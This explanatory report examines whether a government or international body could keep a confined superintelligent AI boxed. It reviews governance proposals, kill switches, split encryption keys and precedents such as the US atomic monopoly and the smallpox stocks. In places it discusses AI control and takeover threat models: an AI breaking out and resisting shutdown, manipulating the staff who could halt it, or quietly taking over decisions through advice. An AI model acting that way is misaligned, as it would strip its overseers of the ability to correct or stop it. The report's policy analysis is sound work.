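# Could a central authority keep an advanced AI confined? Governance, rivals and pressure for release

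## What does it mean to keep an advanced AI confined, and why does it take a government?

A boxed, or confined, AI is a system that people can consult but that cannot act freely in the world. In the simplest version, it runs on computers with no outside connection, and a few approved people type in questions and read the answers. Writers on AI risk also call a system that only answers questions an "oracle AI". Confinement matters most for superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and picture cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research.

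People would build a boxed AI because they want its answers but do not trust it enough to let it act. It might find cures and design new energy sources, but it might also pursue goals its makers never intended, even if they meant well. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) counted confinement and oracle AI among the most promising measures for the medium term. For the long term they preferred systems that learn human values or resemble human minds in their design, which suggests they saw confinement as a way to buy time.

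Confinement also makes the system less useful. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) writes that the more people fear a breakout, the less of the AI's technology they can use. The safe course, he says, is to use only inventions that people can understand and build themselves. Everyone involved would therefore know that a free superintelligence could offer more than a confined one.

The political questions arise only if the box works, so this report assumes that engineers can build one that does. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) dispute that assumption in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, arguing that strict containment would require simulations that are infeasible in theory as well as in practice.

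### Why a company's locked room is not enough

Sotala (2016) argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that one group's successful confinement of an AI is of limited benefit if another group later builds one and sets it free on purpose. This challenges the common view that confinement, or "boxing", solves the problem, since even a company that never makes a mistake in confining its own system doesn't prevent another company from releasing one.

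Much of the technical literature left this point out. In the comments under *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Sotala complained that four well-known papers on containment, published between 2010 and 2016, discussed only whether it was feasible. A reader could conclude that a secure box would be enough. Another commenter replied that serious researchers had always regarded several organisations holding oracle AIs for a significant time as a "world-ending failure". On this view, the important question is whether a group with the *only* oracle AI could use a six-month lead to make the world safe. The commenter added that researchers avoided saying so in public because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

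Both sides of that exchange agree that confining an AI gains time, and how much depends on how far behind the others are. Present-day models give a rough idea of the gap, with the best evidence coming from open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) are published for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capability. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months on its own hacking tests, down from six to ten for earlier models. Competitors with closed models can be even closer. Two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had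 observed came in the same month, April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These numbers may not apply to superintelligence. Even a short lead could be decisive if an AI went from below human level to far above it within days, as in some of Tegmark's scenarios, but competitors would have ample time to catch up if that took decades. In either case, a company that plans to keep its system boxed for many years needs a plan for dealing with its competitors, unless it intends to use its lead to stop them.

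A company is badly placed to do that. It cannot search a competitor's premises, restrict who buys chips or send anyone to prison, and the state in which it operates can seize its system. It is also competing with other developers. Bostrom and colleagues describe how developers competing to be first might spend less on safety research, refuse delays for installing and testing controls, and drop any control method that uses a lot of computing power or hampers performance. Confinement hampers performance more than most control methods do. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that a world at risk from such coordination failures could restore stability by centralising control of the dangerous technology, or by monitoring closely enough to detect and intercept anyone who moves to use it destructively. A company that did either worldwide would in effect be a government.

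*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* calls the remaining difficulty the "deployment problem": after somebody has built a powerful and safe system, somebody else may still deploy a dangerous one. Game theory offers a general answer, which Tegmark describes. When cheating can ruin cooperation that benefits everyone, the members may all gain by giving some power to a higher level that can punish cheats. The arrangement lasts only while those at each level do better by keeping to it than by breaking it. One national government does not fully meet the need, because it faces other governments much as a company faces other companies, so the proposals range from a single state's project to a world body.

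### Three tasks and four failures

The authority here is whoever holds the boxed AI and decides who may use it. It could be a government, a group of governments or an international body. It has to keep the AI confined, keep rivals from succeeding and stay united. It can fail at these tasks in four ways even if the AI never escapes by its own efforts.

The simplest way confinement can fail is release, in which people with access decide to end or loosen it. A parliament could release the system by open vote, or a single technician could do it during a night shift. Sotala lists motives ranging from competitive pressure to desperation.

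A leak is the theft or unauthorised copying of the system, so that someone outside the authority holds it. The original system stays confined and under guard, while the thief runs a copy under their own rules.

Capture means that one faction inside the authority takes sole control of the AI. The system may again stay perfectly confined, which is part of the danger, because a boxed AI is still enormously useful to whoever can question it. A general who is the only person allowed to consult a superintelligence, for example, has no need to let it out. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that advanced AI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the group that controls it.

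Finally, a project outside the authority may build an AI of similar power without the same confinement. Even if the rival did confine its AI, the situation would be little safer. Tegmark argues that having two superintelligent AIs, each confined by competing humans, would be unstable and probably wouldn't last long. Whichever side believed it had the stronger AI would be tempted to strike first, while the weaker side would be tempted to loosen its AI's confinement in order to win.

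One failure can cause another, so giving each task to a separate agency is not enough to solve the problem. For example, news that a rival is close to success is an argument for releasing the system, and a faction that fears losing power has a reason to copy the system while it still can.

One case falls outside all four definitions. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. The system is making the decisions even though nobody has released it. An official who follows its recommendation also has a defence if things go badly. An authority could confine its AI flawlessly and still gradually reach this position over a decade or two of good advice.

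### Why release is a one-way step

Confinement fails if the system is released even once, so small daily risks add up. Suppose the chance of a release on any given day is one in ten thousand, independent of previous days. The chance that the system is still confined after a year is 0.9999^365, or about 96%. After ten years it is 69%, and after fifty years 16%. A constant daily chance is a crude assumption, since an authority might learn from near misses or grow careless after a quiet decade. But if the daily risk stays above some fixed level, however small, a release becomes nearly certain over a long enough period.

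The other half of the asymmetry is that a release probably cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. A freed superintelligence would be even harder to recall, because an AI that outthinks its former keepers could stop them from confining it again. In Tegmark's fictional account of an AI called Prometheus, the people who dislike what happens after it breaks out find that they cannot simply switch it off.

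"Probably" matters here because an authority can loosen confinement by degrees. If it lets a hundred more scientists put questions to the system, it can withdraw their access the following week. It might also be able to reverse a decision to let the system run one laboratory. But the authority may not know which step is the last one it can reverse, and each step that goes well makes the next look safer than it is.

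Supporters of release therefore have an advantage over opponents. If they lose the argument, they can raise it again next year, under a new government or in the middle of a war, whereas a single decision to release the AI is permanent, however many well-reasoned refusals came before it. This does not show that release would be a mistake, and waiting has drawbacks too. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who care a great deal about their own survival may judge a path to superintelligence by whether it comes fast enough to save them.

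### The singleton and the enslaved god

Much of the thinking about a central authority that could keep an advanced AI under control starts from Nick Bostrom's idea of the "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The concept is broader than world government, since a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

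An authority with a boxed AI would not need all of these powers, and could leave taxes alone, for example. But where AI is concerned, it would need the first power more or less in full, because its supremacy would be under threat from rival projects outside and from capture within. It is doubtful that anyone could hold that power over one technology without gaining it over much else, because so many of the world's activities run on computers.

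Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races that a world of independent powers may be unable to stop. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state today may lose ground to competitors, lose people to emigration or face intervention from abroad, and its subjects can look to better-run countries as a model. None of these correctives would work on a bad singleton. Trying to create one by force while other states still have significant power would also be risky. Bostrom nonetheless thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanent.

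Tegmark put a boxed AI into this picture. Of the twelve futures in his book, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises, the one he calls the "enslaved god" has humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce extraordinary technology and wealth. The result could be a world without disease or poverty, or a brutal tyranny, depending on who gives the orders. Even good controllers face what Tegmark calls a race between the growing power of the technology and the wisdom with which they use it, and noble aims can turn into horrible ones over a few generations. He names four dimensions in which any lasting system of control has to strike a balance:

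| Dimension | Danger on one side | Danger on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | A single leader acts efficiently, but power corrupts and succession is risky | Shared leadership gives up some of that efficiency |
| Inner threats | A group colludes, or one leader takes over | Power scatters into bureaucracy and fragments |
| Outer threats | A structure that is too open lets outsiders, or the AI, change its values | A structure that is too closed fails to learn and adapt |
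| Goal stability | Too much drift turns a utopia into a dystopia | Too little drift leaves the goals unfit for new technology |

These are good tests of whether an authority could keep its system confined and stay united, but they barely cover rivals. Tegmark's "outer threats" are influences on the leadership, and he sets competing AIs aside before giving the list because he thinks a world with two of them would be too unstable to last. His tests therefore assume that someone has already won.

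The record he cites is still discouraging. Most organisations fall apart within years or decades, and he counts the Catholic Church as the only one to have survived for two millennia. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution based on advanced AI could last far longer. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. The paper claims only that this is feasible and doesn't estimate how likely it is. The claim also depends on AI systems carrying out the institution's values competently and faithfully, which requires much more trust in AI than confining one implies.

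Two of Tegmark's other scenarios deal with the rivals directly. In "Gatekeeper", people build a superintelligence whose one goal is to prevent the creation of another, with as little interference as possible. It watches for attempts, discourages the researchers and, if that fails, sabotages their work. Humans otherwise run their own affairs, and the gatekeeper does not help them, even if they are about to go extinct. This AI acts in the world all the time instead of being confined, so the outcome depends on people having given it the right goal at the start.

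In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, there is no superintelligence because a worldwide surveillance state bans the research, and people keep one another in check under rules nobody can change. Tegmark thinks only a global totalitarian state could make people give up a technology on this scale, because any country that defected would gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over. His example is the First Opium War of 1839, in which Britain defeated China, which had invented gunpowder but developed firearms less aggressively. One war is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though the economic reasoning is somewhat persuasive. He concedes that past totalitarian states generally collapsed, but says they had poorer tools. A former officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, recalled being able to tap only forty phones at a time.

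An authority with a boxed AI would have to do much of the policing done by the surveillance state in Tegmark's "1984" scenario, because its confined AI could not act as a gatekeeper. It would also have to guard the AI itself, which that state never built. It would gain superhuman advice and something valuable to share with the people it asks to obey. But Tegmark's surveillance state stays calm partly because it has deleted the idea of superintelligence from the records, so most people do not know what they are missing. People living with a boxed AI would know that it exists, and its inventions would keep reminding them.

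## What arrangements have been proposed?

Three detailed designs would give one authority control of the most advanced AI and bar everyone else from building it. One would create a world research facility, another a US government project, and the third a body owned by a coalition of states. All three are plans for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any economically useful task a person can. They weren't written as plans for guarding a finished superintelligence, so they mostly treat release as a decision to deploy a model or hand over its weights. But under each design, the authority would at some point hold a powerful system it had not released, and the design's rules would determine how long that system stayed confined.

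### One facility for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest monopoly, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute (computing power), initially 10^24 basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Cloud computing companies would have to refuse larger jobs, and members would check one another's enforcement. Members would also stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules. The plan depends on finding rival projects in time. The limit would also have to keep falling, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute.

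The facility would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and they could go to prison for disclosing secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral host country and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both the US and China. A small neutral state would be unlikely to seize the system, though it couldn't do much to defend the site against a great power.

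Few people would use the AI directly. The consortium would start with narrow systems for scientific problems, such as finding medical treatments, and share the results with all members after checking that they were safe. It would also vet its research before releasing it to other scientists, even those in member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues write that many countries could take part in the ban with only a few taking part in the most advanced research. This arrangement is close to the simplest kind of boxed AI. It is probably temporary, however, since they expect member states eventually to deploy general-purpose systems that the consortium considers controllable.

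The plan is vague about who would make that decision. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper, would let the consortium's researchers and "world leaders" go ahead with powerful systems once they had compelling evidence of safety. Neither paper contains a voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the scientists were satisfied and half the governments were not. Miotti also describes a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly halting dangerous AI development or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would rehearse it every few months, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. But the switch mostly protects the world from companies outside the consortium, and nobody outside has an equivalent to use against the consortium itself.

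Hausenloy and colleagues openly set political feasibility aside. They imagine the US and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, with these bans later growing into a treaty. That is fair for a paper that sets out to describe a goal, but it leaves unexplained why a country ahead in AI would give up its lead.

### One government's project

A single state could act without a treaty. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should take control.

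The US government might not need to nationalise any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used it to take most of the available computing power, nobody else in the country could train a leading model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The act would not bind foreign developers, so she proposes a separate body to track their progress and plan for crises, such as an adversary threatening to bomb the project. She keeps this body apart from the teams building the AI because it might otherwise exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster.

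Inside the project, a civilian board of technical experts would hold most of the veto power, and Congress would pass a law making its decisions binding. At each major checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The checkpoints would come before and after the main phase of training, before any use of the model inside the project, and whenever someone wants to give the model more access to systems, data or computing power. This last checkpoint would cover most forms of release, such as connecting the model to the internet.

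Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the AI board the way the US appoints the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. She does not say how large a supermajority the AI board would need to approve a release, but if it required four votes out of five, no party could approve one by itself.

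Halting would be much easier. Any member of the technical staff who feared an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run by telling a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt, but someone on site would have to carry it out because the data centre would have no outside connection. She suggests requiring a supermajority, among other decisions, for resuming work after a pause.

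For slower disagreements, she proposes a dissent channel based on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel from outside the employee's chain of command would have to resolve the complaint, and the employee could appeal. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. Fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels, even where agencies forbid retaliation.

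These rules could keep a system confined for a very long time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, in which case the board should keep refusing. The rules offer weaker protection against capture. She limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic uses of the AI to the rest of the government. A president could therefore use a perfectly confined system to gain power, and the board might have no grounds to object. She does want a plan for responding to an "internal coup", possibly through an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but military intervention would be little help if the commander-in-chief were among the plotters.

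### Intelsat for AGI

One proposal is to give other governments a share of control. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, whoever controlled the project could disarm other states or stop them from catching up. With several governments in charge, the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Forethought also wants each country's voting power to stay fixed, because a country might otherwise multiply its votes by creating digital citizens.

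The philosopher William MacAskill has turned this idea into a concrete plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the plan and a draft treaty. The model is Intelsat, the organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. They would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

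Countries that stayed out but stopped training such models would be in "good standing". They would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its profits, the right to trade AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that carried on would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but MacAskill assumes the US would not accept it as a founder, so it would have no veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to ban the technology, instead proposes an executive council that starts with only the US and China, both of which must agree to any proactive decision.

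The voting rule in MacAskill's plan is meant to satisfy the US without giving it full control. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the US could settle them alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

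With nine founders, six must agree to a release, so any four can block it. This requirement is what restrains the US. If only founders vote, the US has 52 of 67 points, or about 78%, which meets the two-thirds vote threshold on its own, but it would still need five other founders to agree. The others could not release the system without the US either, because their combined votes fall short of two thirds.

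The draft treaty, however, leaves out the count of founders. It asks only for two thirds of the vote share on major decisions, so how much power the US has depends on who else has bought voting equity:

| Who votes | Points of voting equity | US share | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders, plus countries that have bought 11 points | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, just |
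| Founders, plus countries that have bought all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | No, it needs 8 more points |

These figures assume that the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If it did carry votes, the US would still start with 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%. And if companies bought most of the equity on sale, the US might never lose its two-thirds share. It could then release the weights without any ally's vote. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the US could change the other rules too.

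This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The original Intelsat did not have this gap. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, but the US always needed some allied support. Adding the same rule to an AGI treaty would take only one sentence.

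The arrangement would also be temporary. The draft requires members to agree on a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought favours a time limit because people will be better able to design such an institution once they have AGI to help them. The original Intelsat members renegotiated too, and the US accepted a 40% cap on its votes. But everyone then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If the US lead in AI were growing, its partners would be renegotiating from a weaker position than they started with.

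### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's plan has physical safeguards in case a member ignores the votes. Only one of them, the location of the computers, appears in the draft treaty. Half the computers would be in the US and half in other founding countries, so that no government could seize them all. Putting half in the US also makes the plan more attractive to Americans.

The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. MacAskill is concerned that the US might take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. If it did, a single ally could shut them down.

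The model weights would be encrypted, and each of the nine founders would hold one part of the key. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The key is a number, and a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is that number. Each founder receives a different point on the curve. Six points are enough to determine the polynomial, so any six founders can work out the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who pool their parts learn nothing about it. The mathematics therefore enforces the six-founder requirement, whatever the treaty says. A spy who steals one country's part has nothing useful, and the project can still recover the key if up to three founders lose their parts.

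*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies. It notes that members may want full copies of the weights, partly because running a model in several places is faster and more efficient. But each copy gives thieves another target and gives one more government the ability to release the system on its own.

Splitting the key works best while nobody is using the AI. Answering even one question normally requires unlocked weights, so the founders have to combine their parts of the key, which leaves a usable copy of the model inside the data centre's machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a partial solution, "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and the model runs only in approved facilities unless an oversight body issues a key. The system could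 require several parties to authorise the key jointly. Model locking does not prevent misuse inside the facility, though, and the hardware is still vulnerable to attack. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced secure computing systems rely on dozens of components, and compromising any one of them can expose the weights. The founders would also need to verify one another's security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

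### Easy to stop, hard to release

Both the American project and Intelsat for AGI make it much easier to halt work than to release the AI. One worried engineer or one founding country can halt the work, while release requires a supermajority. This makes sense when a mistaken release may be permanent, since an unnecessary halt only causes a delay.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 20% chance of favouring release in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that the US and at least five others all favour it is about 0.2%. Suppose each also has an independent 5% chance that year of using its kill switch for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. The chance that at least one does so is about 37%. The project would suffer frequent shutdowns, and a founder could threaten one whenever it wanted a concession. Such threats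 would give founders more leverage as the world's hospitals and power grids came to rely more on the AI's help.

The 0.2% figure is also too low, because allied governments would tend to change their minds together. They read much of the same intelligence and would face the same wars and rivals. If a crisis persuaded Washington to release the system, five of its closest partners might well agree.

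### Who enforces the rules when half the machines are in one country?

Suppose the project succeeds, and the American government sends soldiers to the data centres on its territory to keep the AI for itself. The other founders cannot vote to punish it, because enforcement is a major decision and they lack the votes to pass one without the US. Their only remaining option is to use the kill switches.

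A switch that works by sending a stop signal would fail here because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes, whoever owns a chip controls what information reaches it and can block the signal. The only reliable remote switch is a licence that expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build one by placing thousands of small circuits throughout each chip. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero, adds to it when it receives a valid licence, and subtracts from it with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the circuit shuts down the part of the chip it controls. A thief would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of a modern AI chip. Several parties could share control of the licensing key. If every licence needed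 the approval of all nine founders, any one of them could stop the machines by not approving the next licence.

This is the most promising answer, but it does not fully fit the American case. Petrie's main concern is a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend, and he treats defending against a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal. The state in this case might also have influence over the companies that design the chips. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a network failure does not stop everything. A government that seized a running system would have those days to copy the unlocked weights to ordinary chips without these circuits. Members of the project promise to stop training large models elsewhere, but they keep their other data centres.

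Without working switches, the constraints are mostly political. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that great powers would comply with a treaty mainly to protect their reputations if its members could not shut down one another's AI infrastructure. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain. The Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines that make advanced chips, and others could withhold parts and materials. This would hurt the US over several years, but the chips already in its data centres would keep working. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the commitments after one member gained a decisive advantage.

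MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept foreign kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would be easier to negotiate, but the American machines would keep running in the situation the switches are meant for. In either version, the allies' best chance is to act before a seizure, while the weights are still locked, so they would have to act based only on a suspicion.

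| | MAGIC | US government project | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the system | An international consortium at one isolated site in a neutral country | The US government | Nine founding states, with half the computers in the US |
| Who may use it | The consortium's researchers; members share the results | Project staff, for uses the board approves; the government decides on strategy | The project and its members; countries in good standing get restricted access |
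| Who decides on release | Researchers and world leaders, with no voting rule | A supermajority of an expert board | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders; the draft treaty omits the founders' count |
| Who can stop it | World leaders, through an emergency procedure | Any technical staff member at first, or the president | Any founder, if the kill switches work |
| What happens to outsiders | A ban on large training runs, with export controls and sanctions | A possible shortage of chips at home; intelligence and diplomacy abroad | Benefits if they stop training large models, loss of AI trade if they don't |

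## Has any authority kept a dangerous technology in few hands?

No government has tried any of these designs, so the best evidence on whether one could last comes from earlier attempts to keep something dangerous in few hands. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Two countries have held the world's official stocks of the smallpox virus for about four decades. Two treaties, one meant to rid the world of biological weapons and the other to limit nuclear weapons to five countries, had very different results.

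### The American bomb, 1945 to 1949

The US tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and remained the only country with one until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It had fewer than 20 bombs to guard as late as 1947. The monopoly also depended on controlling knowledge and uranium, and the American government tried to keep both from the Soviet Union, its wartime ally.

The United States first lost control of the knowledge needed to build an atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's official history, *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, dates Soviet intelligence's first word of British and American plans for a bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944, gave the Soviets detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall,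 another physicist there, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on secrets. None of the three knew the others were spying.

Security officers caught several other people passing on information, or trying to, and removed them from the work. Most of the spies acted from belief rather than for money, and they usually approached Soviet intelligence themselves. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and the Soviets never found out who it was. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, saying his conscience had compelled him, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. He got the maximum sentence of fourteen years.

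The first Soviet bomb had almost the same design as the one the US tested in 1945. The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought it forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says the Soviets would have built a bomb eventually without spying, but more slowly and at greater cost. If so, perfect secrecy might have extended the US monopoly from four years to five or six.

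Uranium looked like the stronger barrier. In 1944 the US and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's supply, at the urging of General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project. The project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to avoid questions from Congress, according to the museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that by December 1945 the trust's countries controlled 97% of the output from countries then producing uranium. He also warned that complete control was impossible. Russia and Argentina had 65% of the large, low-grade deposits, which were worth mining only for someone who ignored the cost, as Stalin did.

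The belief that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviets also misled the Americans watching for a Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany. In early 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole US produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month. CIA analysts estimated that Soviet ore reserves were too small to supply that much uranium, and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

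US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb by mid-1953. They repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test in August 1949 and, according to the National Security Archive, again three days before President Truman announced the test. An authority that restricts the sale of AI chips could make the same mistake, because officials who believe their controls are working have a reason to dismiss reports of a rival.

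### The offer to share it

The American government did consider giving up its nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea from 1944, when two senior science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines, run every dangerous plant, and spread the plants among several countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. MacAskill's plan to put half of an AI project's computers outside the US follows the same reasoning.

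Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose as negotiator, presented a harsher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. It removed the Soviet veto over punishments and began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the US had given up much. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the plan would require the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining cards, how much uranium it had and how far its scientists had got, before the US decided whether to continue.

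The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss enforcement. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

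Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the US would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. Many American officials expected the US to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to bargain.

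The US did not use force to stop the Soviet bomb project either. It had the only atomic bombs for four years, and it spent that time on failed negotiations and building more bombs. Some people hope that a group with the only oracle AI could make the world safe during a six-month lead, an eighth of that time. A superintelligent adviser might have found a better plan, but Truman's government would still have had to accept it.

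The US responded to losing its atomic monopoly by building a more dangerous weapon. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman ordered work to continue on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) does not settle how much Fuchs's spying affected that order, but says it definitely influenced Truman's next one. The US tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union had its own three years later.

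### Smallpox in two freezers

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). In 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared it eradicated. Laboratories around the world then had to hand over their remaining samples, and the official stocks are now in Atlanta and Koltsovo, Siberia.

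The dispute over smallpox is about whether to destroy the remaining stocks, not whether to release them, and the countries that hold the virus have succeeded in keeping it for more than thirty years. Grant notes in *WHO punts on smallpox* that the WHO first planned to dispose of the stocks in 1993. In 1996 its assembly set a new date, which it later postponed. In 2002 the assembly decided to keep the virus for research with no deadline because of fears about bioterrorism, VOA reported.

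The dispute over destroying the smallpox virus resumed in 2011, when the US and Russia asked for a five-year delay. Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed at once. It argued that the stocks could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could now make vaccines without live virus, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011). The World Health Assembly agreed to a three-year delay and reaffirmed the goal of destruction, as CIDRAP reported in *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). The subject was still on the assembly's agenda in 2025.

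This is about the closest historical precedent for deciding whether to shut down a boxed AI. The holders always had more research to do, and each delay made the next one seem normal. Anyone planning a temporary AI authority, as MacAskill does, should probably expect similar delays.

The two official smallpox sites have a good record. The last known cases, in Birmingham in 1978, came from a university laboratory. WHO teams inspect both sites every two years. The team that visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

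The Verge Today's *Smallpox vials from 1950s found in fda lab* reported that in July 2014 American officials revealed that someone had found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a government laboratory that was not supposed to have any. For decades, the official list of places holding the virus had been wrong about the United States, one of the two countries trusted to keep it.

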